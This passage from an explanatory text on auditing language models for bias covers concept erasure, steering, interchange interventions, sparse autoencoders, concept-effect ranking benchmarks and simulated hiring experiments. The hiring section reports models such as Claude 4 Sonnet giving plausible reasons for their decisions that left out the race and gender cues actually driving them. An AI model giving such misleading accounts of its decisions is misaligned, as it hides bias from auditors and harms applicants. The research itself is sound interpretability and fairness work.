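Changing one direction may leave the attribute readable from other directions. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender from word vectors, lists of numbers that each represent a word, by projecting out directions such as the difference between "he" and "she". Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg later found that much of the gender information remained.

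Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues responded with iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020). The auditor trains a probe, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this on what is left until no probe does better than always guessing the larger group. They ran 35 rounds on word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a weighted sum, still reached 85.0%.

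The two-activation example shows why INLP can take so many rounds. The first round removes the direction (1.8, 0.6), but the groups still have different averages, and a second probe correctly identifies the gender of 67% of applicants. The second round removes the only dimension left, so every applicant has the activations (0, 0). This erases gender along with all other information. Removing the direction *u* instead gives both groups the same average in one step and preserves the reading along (0.8, −0.6).

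*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) confirmed this on real word vectors. A single projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. INLP did better on one test of stereotyped word associations, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so they may have come from removing other information.

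Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that if all groups have the same average activations, no linear predictor of group membership can do better than a constant guess. This is because the average of a weighted sum over a group depends only on the group's average activations. The result holds for any convex measure of error, such as squared error or the loss that logistic regression minimises. Conversely, if no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, the groups' averages must be equal, and every activation has zero covariance with group membership.

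Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. Its formula is

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the overall average. The matrix *W* rescales the activations so that they have equal variance and no correlation, *P* picks out the part that is correlated with the attribute, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling.

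With two groups, this moves each applicant along the difference of means, by a distance that allows for noise. In the example, the distance is *w*·(*h* − *μ*)/(*w*·*u*), where *w* is the probe's weights. So LEACE uses the probe's direction to measure gender and the difference of means to change it. For the woman with activations (2, 1), the distance is 2.19, compared with 1.5 under the midpoint edit, and her score falls to −0.07 instead of 0.9. Averaged over all women, both edits lower the score by exactly 2.1 points. An auditor who reports average effects on a score like this one would get the same answer from either, but the two edits could flip different applicants' decisions.

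The erasure guarantee holds only for the data that the auditor used to compute the averages, and only against linear classifiers. He, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the attribute may remain linearly readable among people who share a task label, such as the same diagnosis. The guarantee also doesn't apply to Karvonen and Marks's edit, because dividing by the standard deviations usually turns the direction away from the difference of means, so some of the difference between the groups' averages remains.

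### Does the choice of eraser matter?

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They used each method to erase information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while a probe could still recover some of the information after INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds. Erasure affected BERT's word predictions most at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP. INLP's effect is hard to attribute to parts of speech because the method removed hundreds of dimensions.

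They then erased part-of-speech information from every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Editing one layer changes the inputs to later layers, so they worked through the layers from first to last, computing each layer's eraser from activations that already reflected the earlier edits. The table gives the prediction error of the language model LLaMA 7B in bits per byte of text.

| What they removed from every layer | Prediction error |
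|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 |
| Random directions, as many as for parts of speech | 0.69 |
| Parts of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 |
| Parts of speech, with SAL, an older method | 3.24 |

Removing random directions is an essential control because almost any damage to a network can change its output. Here it made no difference, so the model depends on the information that LEACE removed. The apparent effect was about two and a half times as large with SAL, which ignores correlations between activations. An auditor who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on grammar, and the same could happen with gender.

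Other erasers differ from LEACE in how they find the edit or in what they preserve. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE, an older method that trains a linear predictor to recover the concept and a projection of limited size to prevent this. SPLINCE meets the same condition as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. He et al. propose a version of LEACE that equalises the groups' averages separately within each task label, for example among patients with a disease and those without it. For an auditor, this is close to comparing equally qualified men and women, but it requires knowing both the group and the correct outcome for everyone in the contrast set.

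### Retraining the model to forget

All of these edits assume that the auditor can find the concept along a few straight directions. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, avoid this assumption by training a second copy of the language model to forget the concept. They start from BERT and continue its training with two extra classifiers attached. One tries to predict the concept that the model should forget, and the other tries to predict a control concept that it should remember. In simplified notation, the training minimises

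*L* = *L*(language) + *L*(control) − λ*L*(concept).

Each *L* on the right is an error. The classifier for the unwanted concept learns to reduce its own error, while the minus sign makes the rest of the model learn to increase it, with λ setting how strongly. The language term keeps the model good at its original tasks, such as filling in missing words.

The control concept addresses the problem in the table above, where editing gender also changed experience. In their main example, Feder and colleagues measure how much adjectives affect a classifier that labels news articles as positive or negative. Writers choose different adjectives for different politicians, so training the copy to lose information about adjectives could also make it lose information about which politician the article is about. To prevent this, they add the politician as a control. They criticise INLP for having no such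 control and so tending to overestimate a concept's effect. In a hiring audit, gender could be the concept to remove and experience the control.

Feder and colleagues measure the effect by comparing the class probabilities a classifier produces from the original representation with those it produces from the retrained one. They add up the absolute differences across classes for each text, then average these sums over all texts. If an applicant's probability of an interview falls from 0.70 to 0.55, the probability of no interview rises from 0.30 to 0.45, and the effect for that applicant is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30.

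This measure has no sign, so it can't show whether a concept helped or hurt anyone. It can also be above zero when the concept has no effect, because any further training slightly changes a model's outputs. An auditor would need to compare the result with that of a copy trained for just as long without the forgetting term. As with deleting a column and retraining, the measure compares two different models, only one of which makes the real decisions.

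### Steering

Erasure shows what a model does without a concept. An auditor may also want to know how its decisions respond as the concept gets stronger or weaker. Steering adds a multiple of the concept direction to the activations:

*h*′ = *h* + *αu*.

For the woman with activations (2, 1), steering with *α* = −1.5 gives the same result as moving her to the midpoint. The two edits differ for other applicants because the midpoint edit gives everyone a reading of 0.5, while steering shifts everyone's reading by the same amount. Steering would move the average man from −1.0 to −2.5, further from the women's average than most men are. Large multiples can therefore push the model into states that real applications seldom or never produce.

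In the example, the score changes by exactly 1.4 points per unit of *α*, whatever the applicant's activations are. Real networks are not linear, so auditors should try several positive and negative values of *α*. Testing only one value would be misleading if a small push changed few decisions but a larger one reversed many. TCAV's sensitivity is the change in the score per unit of *α* as *α* approaches zero.

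### Swapping part of one applicant's representation for another's

An interchange intervention takes the new value from a real input instead of from a formula. The auditor runs the model on a source applicant and a target applicant, replaces part of the target's representation with the same part of the source's, and then runs the rest of the model. The result shows what the model would decide about the target if that part of the representation matched the source's. It is hard to know which part to replace.

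Swapping individual activations can fail even in a tiny network. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe a network that outputs yes only if both of its binary inputs are 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two activations, and outputs yes if their sum exceeds 1.8.

The target input (0, 1) produces activations (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) produces (0.60, 1.28). Changing the target's first input to 1 should change its answer to yes. But swapping in only the source's first activation gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer is still no. If the auditor first rotates both sets of activations back by 20 degrees, replaces the target's first coordinate with the source's and then restores the rotation, the result is (0.60, 1.28). This adds up to 1.88,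 so the answer is yes. The swap works after the rotation because the network stores each input along its own direction, which spans both activations.

The method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, use it to look for race in two small language models that decide on university and job applications. If *R* is a candidate subspace, a set of directions that might together encode race, the swap is

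*h*′ = *P*⊥*h*(target) + *P*·*h*(source),

where *P* keeps only the part of the activations inside *R*, and *P*⊥ keeps only the part outside it. In the hiring example with *R* = *u*, take a man with activations (1, −2). His gender reading is −1.0. Swapping it into the woman with activations (2, 1) gives (0.2, −1.4) and a score of −1.2. His reading along (0.8, −0.6) is 2.0, but this is outside the subspace, so she keeps her own reading of 1.0.

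Nguyen and Tan learn the subspace in four steps.

1. Pair up applicants with different names and qualifications.
2. Put the source's name into the target's application, run the model and record its decision.
3. Run the target's original application, but swap the candidate subspace from the source.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent so that the decisions in step 3 match those in step 2 as often as possible.

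They then calculate the interchange accuracy on new pairs, which is the share in which the two decisions agree:

interchange accuracy = (pairs where both interventions give the same decision) / (all pairs).

The decision should change in half of the pairs and stay the same in the other half, so a useless subspace would score about 50%. The best subspaces in Gemma 2B reached 85% for admissions and 84% for hiring, and the best in LLaMA 3.2 3B reached 72%. These scores came at the final word fragment of the prompt, just before the model answers. Accuracy at many other positions was no better than chance.

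*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable would mean that all the swaps have the effects the auditor's hypothesis predicts. But it doesn't prove that the subspace encodes the concept the auditor has in mind. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether a sentence stays true when one word is replaced, as it does when "mammal" replaces "dog". They found a subspace for this relation with 100% accuracy, but closer inspection showed that it encoded the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. Similarly, a "race subspace" learned by swapping names might encode the names themselves, or the social class they suggest, because swapping names can change those too.

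Large subspaces are another reason for caution, because they can hold plenty of information other than race. Nguyen and Tan got their best results for reducing bias with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant called boundless distributed alignment search, which learns how many dimensions a concept needs, so the auditor doesn't have to try different sizes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) presents a more general form in which the learned transformation can be any invertible function, with a separate subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

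An auditor can also erase race using a learned subspace, either by deleting the subspace or by replacing it with its average over applicants of all races. Using the average was safer, just as the midpoint edit was safer than the zero edit. Deleting the subspace made Gemma reject every job applicant, but so did deleting 500 random dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders

So far the auditor has had to name a concept before looking for it. A sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates instead. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. In the basic version,

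*z* = max(0, *Ah* + *a*), *ĥ* = *Dz* + *d*,

where *z* lists the strength of each feature, each column of the matrix *D* is one feature's direction, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt set of activations. Training minimises

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …).

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second penalises active features. Features usually far outnumber activations, so a model's overlapping encodings can separate into features that each respond to something recognisable.

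An auditor of a hiring model would look for features that are more active for women than for men, read the texts that activate them most, and guess what they represent. Changing feature *i* from *z*ᵢ to a new value *z*ᵢ* means adding (*z*ᵢ* − *z*ᵢ) times its direction to the activations. This is a form of steering in which the amount added depends on the applicant. In a 2024 demonstration that Nguyen and Tan cite, Anthropic strengthened features related to the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, which then began to mention the bridge in all its conversations.

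Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so they may turn up a proxy that nobody thought to test, such as a feature for a regional dialect. But the descriptions of features are guesses. A model may also split its encoding of gender among many features, and changing only one of them would then understate the effect. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for controlling what language models write, simpler methods did better than sparse autoencoders. This gives an auditor who already has labelled examples of the concept a reason to prefer a difference of means, but sparse autoencoders may still be useful for finding concepts to test.

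### Labels, access and assumptions

In practice, the methods differ mainly in what the auditor must know about the applicants, how much of the model the auditor can access, and what must be true of the encoding for the result to be meaningful.

| Method | Labels needed | Access needed | Assumption about the encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Group of each example | Read activations | A weighted sum can separate the groups |
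| TCAV | Examples of the concept and random examples | Read activations and gradients | One direction represents the concept, at least for small changes |
| Difference of means with a midpoint edit | Two sets of examples, one per group | Read and change activations | The groups differ mainly along one direction |
| INLP and LEACE | Group of each example | Read and change activations | The model uses only linear traces of the concept |
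| CausaLM | Concept and control concepts for each text | Retrain the model | A classifier can detect the concept well enough to train against |
| Steering | None beyond those used to find the direction | Change activations | Moving along the direction changes the concept and little else |
| Distributed alignment search | Pairs of inputs, plus the model's decisions after an input edit | Change activations and compute gradients | The concept has its own subspace, separate from other information |
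| Sparse autoencoder | None for training, some to interpret features | Read activations for training, change them for edits | Activations are sums of a few recognisable features |

Labels are a bigger obstacle for language models than the table suggests. A language model splits a résumé into hundreds of word fragments, each with its own activations, and Karvonen and Marks point out that individual fragments often have no labels. They therefore give every fragment the label of the whole text and average over all the fragments. This is easy to do, but it mixes the few fragments that convey gender with many that don't.

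Wu and colleagues propose training a stand-in, called a causal proxy model, for models whose activations outsiders can't access. ("Proxy" here means a substitute for the model, not for a protected attribute.) The stand-in learns to produce the same outputs as the original, both on ordinary texts and on versions in which one concept has a different value. In one variant, training also forces it to keep each concept in its own set of activations, so that an auditor can change the concept by swapping those activations. Wu and colleagues trained it on restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one opinion, such as the verdict on the food. They also got good results with pairs of existing reviews that differed in only one of the labelled opinions, which are much cheaper to collect. The stand-in can predict how the original would respond to a change of concept, but its activations don't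 show where or how the original encodes gender.

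## How are concepts ranked by their effect, and how accurate are the rankings?

If changing an applicant's gender moves a hiring model's score by 5 points, it is hard to tell whether that is a lot without comparing it to the effects of other concepts. It would be alarming if ten years of experience moved the score by 4 points, and less so if they moved it by 40. Bertrand and Mullainathan made the same kind of comparison when they expressed the value of a White name in years of experience. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* that judging a hiring model's fairness requires knowing whether it ranks irrelevant concepts such as gender above relevant ones such as experience. However, a protected attribute that ranks only tenth can still keep people from being hired.

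### From effects to an ordered list

The auditor starts with a table showing the change in each applicant's score when each concept changes, with one row per applicant and one column per concept. Averaging each column and sorting the averages ranks the concepts, but a different sample of applicants might give a different ranking. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, show this with a model trained on bike-sharing data. They ranked the model's inputs on each of 1,000 samples of 50 records. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, with the month and the working-day indicator in different places, appeared in 29.1%.

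Their remedy is to give each item a range of possible ranks. Applied to concepts, it has four steps.

1. For each pair of concepts, subtract one effect from the other for every applicant. Comparing effects on the same person allows for the fact that some applicants' scores move easily whatever the auditor changes.
2. Test whether the average difference is above or below zero with a paired t-test, which divides the average by its standard error.
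3. Correct for the number of tests. Holm's method compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that fails.
4. Count the results. A concept's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of concepts with significantly larger effects. Its worst possible rank is the total number of concepts minus the number with significantly smaller effects.

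Suppose an auditor tests four concepts on 400 applicants, and the differences in step 1 have a standard deviation of 20 points for each concept. The standard error of each mean difference is then 20/√400 = 1 point.

| Concept | Average effect (points) | Significantly larger | Significantly smaller | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 9 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Education | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2–3 |
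| Gender | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2–3 |
| Hobbies | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The auditor can report that experience matters more than gender, but not whether education matters more than gender. If the tests' assumptions hold, all four ranges are correct at once with at least 95% probability, so the auditor can look at the list before picking out the top of it. Neuhof and Benjamini found that a simpler method, which re-ranks random resamples of the data, produced ranges that failed to cover the true ranks. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) offers similar tests for checking only the top few places when scores vary because the explanation method samples at random.

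Ranking concepts takes many more tests than checking each one for an effect. Arcuschin and colleagues corrected for 100 tests when checking 100 concepts, but ranking those concepts involves 4,950 pairs, each tested in two directions. An auditor who mainly cares about race and gender could avoid most of these tests by choosing in advance a few legitimate concepts to compare them with.

When there are only a few applications, Matton and colleagues estimate effects with a Bayesian model, assuming that concepts of the same kind, such as demographic ones, have effects of similar size. This reduces random error but also pulls the estimates towards each other, which could understate a real difference between the effects of race and age.

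### How the choice of average changes the order

Suppose concept 1 raises the chance of approval by 10 points for half the applicants and lowers it by 10 for the rest, while concept 2 raises it by 3 points for everyone.

| | Signed average | Average of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Concept 2 | 3 | 3 |

Concept 2 ranks first by signed average and concept 1 ranks first by absolute average, because opposite effects on different people cancel in the signed average, as effects along different causal paths did in *PopResume*. The signed average indicates whether a concept helps or hurts a group as a whole, and the absolute average measures how much it affects individuals.

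Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) defines an "absolute causal concept effect" that averages the changes over people before taking the absolute value, so concept 1 would still score zero. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "causal concept effect" for a sum of absolute changes, which would put concept 1 first. Matton and colleagues also ignore the sign, because a model with a gender bias may favour the first candidate in one question and the second in another.

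Averaging absolute effects also has a drawback, because random changes in the score don't cancel out. If rewriting a text shifts the score at random with a standard deviation of 2 points, a concept with no effect will have an average absolute effect of about 1.6 points. One safeguard is to rank a rewrite that changes no concept alongside the others and see which concepts rank above it.

### Unequal doses

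A ranking also depends on how far the auditor changes each concept. Maria's gender counted against her as much as having two fewer years of experience, so it would rank above a one-year change in experience and far below a ten-year change.

Abraham and colleagues trained the language model BERT to predict the star ratings of restaurant reviews. Changing the food in a review from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars, and the same change to the service raised it by 1.42. But changing the food from bad to unmentioned raised it by only 1.00. Food therefore ranks above service if both change from bad to good, but below it if the food changes only from bad to unmentioned.

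No natural unit makes a change of race comparable to a change in experience. An auditor can report that a change of gender has the same effect as, say, two years of experience. This avoids choosing how much to change experience, but it assumes that each year counts about equally. The auditor can instead change experience by the typical gap between two applicants in the pool. That suits a question about one employer's decisions, but the ranking might not carry over to another employer whose applicants differ more in experience.

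### Order-faithfulness

Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if, for any two concept changes, its expected scores *S* are in the same order as the true effects:

*S*(change 1) > *S*(change 2) if and only if effect(change 1) > effect(change 2).

The scores don't have to be accurate or even in the same units as the effects. The formula compares signed effects, so an effect of −20 would rank below one of +1. An auditor interested in importance has to compare absolute values instead.

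Gat and colleagues prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals, such as input edits, are order-faithful if the model's average prediction for the edited texts is the same as it would be after a true intervention. This is a strong condition. They also prove that methods which only analyse existing texts and predictions have no such guarantee. They construct a second world, with a hidden common cause, in which the data look the same but the true order of two effects is reversed. The method produces the same ranking in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them.

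*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) turns this yes-or-no property into a score. For one text and two concept changes, the second change's effect on each possible output is subtracted from the first's, once using the true effects and once using the estimated effects. The score is the share of outputs for which the two differences have the same sign.

Suppose a model sorts applicants into "reject", "maybe" and "hire". The true effect of changing gender minus that of changing experience is (+0.30, −0.09, −0.21), and a method estimates this difference as (+0.07, +0.01, −0.08). The signs agree for "reject" and "hire" but not for "maybe", so the score is 2/3. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if there were no ties.

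### Restaurant reviews as a first benchmark

Measuring order-faithfulness requires knowing the true effects. For *CEBaB*, Abraham and colleagues paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews so that the food, service, ambiance or noise became good, bad or unmentioned. This gave 15,089 texts in all. The change in a model's output between two versions of a review served as the true effect.

They tested six established methods, including TCAV, INLP and CausaLM. Most did worse than a simple form of matching, which finds another real review with the desired combination of opinions and compares the model's outputs for the two. Gat and colleagues later had ChatGPT edit the reviews and tested the results on five models. The average error, where 0 is perfect, was 0.30 for ChatGPT's edits when the prompt included a few examples, 0.58 for simple matching, and 0.66 for a random review with the desired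 opinion. These errors measure how accurately each method estimates the size and direction of effects, not how accurately it ranks them.

### Texts from a known causal model

Toker and colleagues object that a human edit only approximates a counterfactual, so methods may score well on *CEBaB* for resembling human editors. Their benchmark instead generates texts, including ones for job applications, from a causal model they wrote.

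1. Draw the applicant's gender, race and age group at random.
2. Calculate education, experience, socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates from equations that include random noise.
3. Have GPT-4o write a personal statement from these values, following a randomly chosen template and persona. A setting that removes randomness from its output makes the result repeatable.
4. To create the counterfactual, change one concept and recalculate everything that depends on it with the same noise. Then have GPT-4o write a new statement with the same template and persona.

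The equation for education is

education = 0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise,

rounded and limited to the range from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). The codes for race run from 0 for Black to 3 for Asian, with White as 2. Women have the code 0, and so does the youngest of the three age groups. With noise of 0.35, a White woman in the middle age group gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.35 = 1.55, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. If she were Black, she would get 0.75, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's. Toker and colleagues took inspiration from US labour statistics but don't present the equations as a description of reality.

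In this causal model, race and gender influence an applicant's quality only through education. The "true" effect of race on a screening model is therefore a total effect, which includes the effect of losing a degree because of race.

The second dataset contains interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether they will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. The third contains posts from a medical forum, from which a model diagnoses migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The three test sets contain between 932 and 1,317 pairs of texts. Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and only prompted Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o.

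### How the methods scored

The scores in the first two columns are for individual texts and are averaged over the datasets and models on which each method ran. The last column compares complete rankings of the eight concepts in the job applications.

| Method | Error per text (0 is best) | Order-faithfulness per text (1 is best) | Order-faithfulness of the ranking, job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
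| Matching by a trained model's representations | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Matching by predicted probabilities of concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Matching by predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Erasure with LEACE (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | not tested |
| ConceptSHAP with TCAV vectors | not tested | not tested | 0.45 |

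The best method uses a DeBERTa model trained to predict the outcome, such as an applicant's quality. It finds the three existing texts that have the desired concept value and whose representations are most similar to the original text's. It scored 0.88 per text when the model under test was also a trained DeBERTa, but 0.70 for GPT-4o, so its average score somewhat overstates its accuracy for an auditor of a commercial model.

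ConceptSHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide credit among concept vectors, ranked the concepts no better than chance. LEACE also scored low, but its score is weak evidence against erasure in general. Toker and colleagues report that they computed the eraser from the model's final layer and applied it at the embedding layer, where the same direction may not encode the same concept.

The result for Gemini's counterfactuals reverses the earlier finding that a language model's edits are the best explanations. Toker and colleagues attribute this to Gemini editing a text as a person would, without knowing how the causal model links race to education. If so, the edits may be measuring something closer to the effect of race with education held fixed, which is the effect many auditors want. But this can't fully explain the result, because the edits scored worst of all on the medical posts (0.36),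 where changing most symptoms affects no other symptom.

Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch. In one published example, changing an applicant's socioeconomic status from low to medium also added a sentence about leading teams. The benchmark counts any effect of that sentence as an effect of socioeconomic status, but a careful edit would not reproduce that effect. Ties probably matter too. For Llama on the medical posts, the edits scored 0.10, far below guessing, which could happen if many edits left the output unchanged, so that the concepts tied and could not be ranked.

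The choice of prompt may also have slightly worsened the edits' results. Toker and colleagues used the prompt they considered the best of four, which scored 0.54 in a trial on job applications, although another scored 0.58.

### Sensitivity to race and gender

Toker and colleagues also measured how sensitive each model is to each concept. For each text, they added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all outputs, then averaged these sums over texts to get a score between 0 and 2. They concluded that commercial language models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of training meant to reduce bias. However, the only commercial model they tested was GPT-4o, and its results on job applications don't clearly support that conclusion.

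| Model | Race | Gender | Education | Race ÷ education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| DeBERTa | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.30 | 0.55 |
| T5 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o reacted less to both race and education than the three trained models did. Its sensitivity to race relative to education was about the same as theirs, as one would expect if much of the effect of race here is really an effect of education. In the interviews with nurses, GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the five models to race, at 0.72. Llama scored between 0.21 and 0.23 on those interviews for all seven concepts, so its low sensitivity wasn't specific to demographics. Scores this low and uniform could come largely from the rewording of the texts, because absolute changes don't cancel out.

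### Relying on a ranking

Eight concepts form 28 pairs, so a score of 0.78 means that the method ordered about 22 of them correctly. For GPT-4o on job applications, the method with the best average score ordered 18 pairs correctly, while Gemini's edits ordered 21 correctly. An auditor therefore can't assume that the method with the best average score will work best on a particular model.

The errors can also affect the concept the auditor is looking for. According to the benchmark, GPT-4o's decisions on job applications depended most on experience, education and race, in that order. The best matching method put education, experience and age in the top three, while Gemini's edits put education, experience and socioeconomic status in the top three. Both included the two legitimate concepts, education and experience, but left out race.

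Confidence ranges like those of Neuhof and Benjamini do not protect against this kind of error. They account for chance in which applicants are selected, but if a method consistently underestimates the effect of race, testing more applicants will make the auditor more certain of the wrong rank. If edits and matching both show a large gap between two concepts, that is much stronger evidence of their order than a difference of one place in a single list. The auditor can also plant a bias of known size in a copy of the model and check where the method ranks it.

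The benchmark is easier than a real audit in some ways. Matching requires a list of the relevant concepts, and texts that express them. Toker and colleagues had both because they had written the causal model, but a real auditor may not know that a hobby or a turn of phrase belongs on the list. The interventions also vary in size, since the three levels of experience are 2–5, 6–10 and 11–25 years.

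The instructions required GPT-4o to mention every concept explicitly, so a typical statement describes its writer as a 41-year-old Black woman. Even so, human readers could find or infer only 84.7% of the listed values in the job applications. Applicants rarely state their race this way, so the benchmark's scores don't show how well any of these methods would rank race when a text only hints at it.

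## What have internal interventions found in hiring, admissions and medical models?

The clearest results so far come from simulated hiring. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real information technology résumés and made versions whose names and pronouns suggested a Black or White man or woman. They asked language models whether to interview each applicant, and every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. When the prompt contained little besides the résumé, the average gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants was below 2 percentage points in all four open models they tested: three versions of Gemma and Mistral Small 24B.

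They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The gap grew to about 12 points in Mistral and 10 in Gemma-3 12B, in favour of Black applicants. Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

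Karvonen and Marks don't know what causes the gap. It stayed about the same when they deleted the passages in Meta's page that praise diversity, which might have explained its direction, and it favoured the same groups when they used descriptions of General Motors and Palantir instead.

### Reasons that leave out race

Asking the models to reason before they answered reduced the gap but did not reliably remove it. GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants by about 4 points. When the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps were between 5 and 8 points in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

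The models' explanations never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks checked them with a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on who the applicant appeared to be. In one pair, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because of 20 years of increasingly responsible work. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because of an outdated format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies. It noted similar weaknesses in Williams's application but judged that her strengths outweighed them. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

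### A college in place of a name

Employers who worry about bias often remove names from applications. To test whether this helps, Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added a line to each describing the applicant as an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. Howard and Georgetown are in Washington, Morehouse and Emory are in Atlanta, and all four have broadly similar academic standing.

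They reran both tests on the open models with the midpoint edit for race and gender. They learned the directions for the edit from short invented scenarios, not from the résumés. The table gives the racial gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black applicants or, in the last two columns, applicants with a link to a historically Black college.

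| Model | Names, bare prompt | Names, Meta prompt | The same, edited | Colleges, Meta prompt | The same, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 | +2.1 | −0.5 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.2 | +7.6 | −2.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.6 | +7.6 | −1.0 |

If a recruiter had blacked out every name, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B would each still have had a gap of 7.6 points. That is about two thirds of the gap that names produced in Mistral and about three quarters of the gap in Gemma-3 12B. The recruiter could also black out the affiliation, but other clues would remain.

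The averages slightly overstate how well the edit worked, because gaps in opposite directions under different instructions cancel out. With one of the four instructions, women's advantage in Gemma-3 12B grew from 3.6 points to 5.4 after the edit. Each group had only about 220 decisions per instruction, so some of this is probably noise.

### Did the college work as a proxy for race?

The college gap alone doesn't prove that race affected the models' decisions. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also suggest prestige, region and academic focus. They also used only two colleges per group, so the way a model rates a single college, such as Emory, could have produced part of the gap. Their main evidence that race was involved is the effect of the edit. The scenarios used to find the race direction didn't convey race through colleges, so if the gap had come only from Howard's reputation,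 the edit should have had little effect on it.

This evidence is stronger for some models than for others. In Mistral, the edit lowered the interview rate for applicants with a link to a historically Black college from 62% to 51%, while the rate for other applicants fell only from 54% to 52%. One would expect this if the edit removed a bonus that the model gave for race. In Gemma-3 12B, the rate rose from 58% to 68% for applicants with the link and from 50% to 70% for the others. Because the edit made this model much more lenient overall, it's harder to tell how much of the change in the gap came from race.

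Karvonen and Marks didn't compare their edit with edits along random directions, which would have shown whether any edit of that size closes the gap. The small losses on the general-knowledge test are some reassurance, but that test is a different task. The race direction might also capture something besides race, such as social class. Still, the college most likely affected the decisions at least partly through race, and the evidence for this is strongest in Mistral.

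Swapping one college for another was enough to find the gap, and an auditor could have done that without access to the model's activations. The internal intervention added evidence of why the gap arose.

In exploratory work, Karvonen and Marks also looked for signs of bias inside models that seemed fair in the bare prompts. They estimated how much each sparse-autoencoder feature pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". Models with more race or gender features among those with the largest effects tended to have larger gaps in the realistic prompts. If this pattern proved reliable, an auditor might be able to predict a bias before finding a prompt that reveals it. But they tested few models and could have run the analysis in many ways, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions.

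### Race subspaces in two small models

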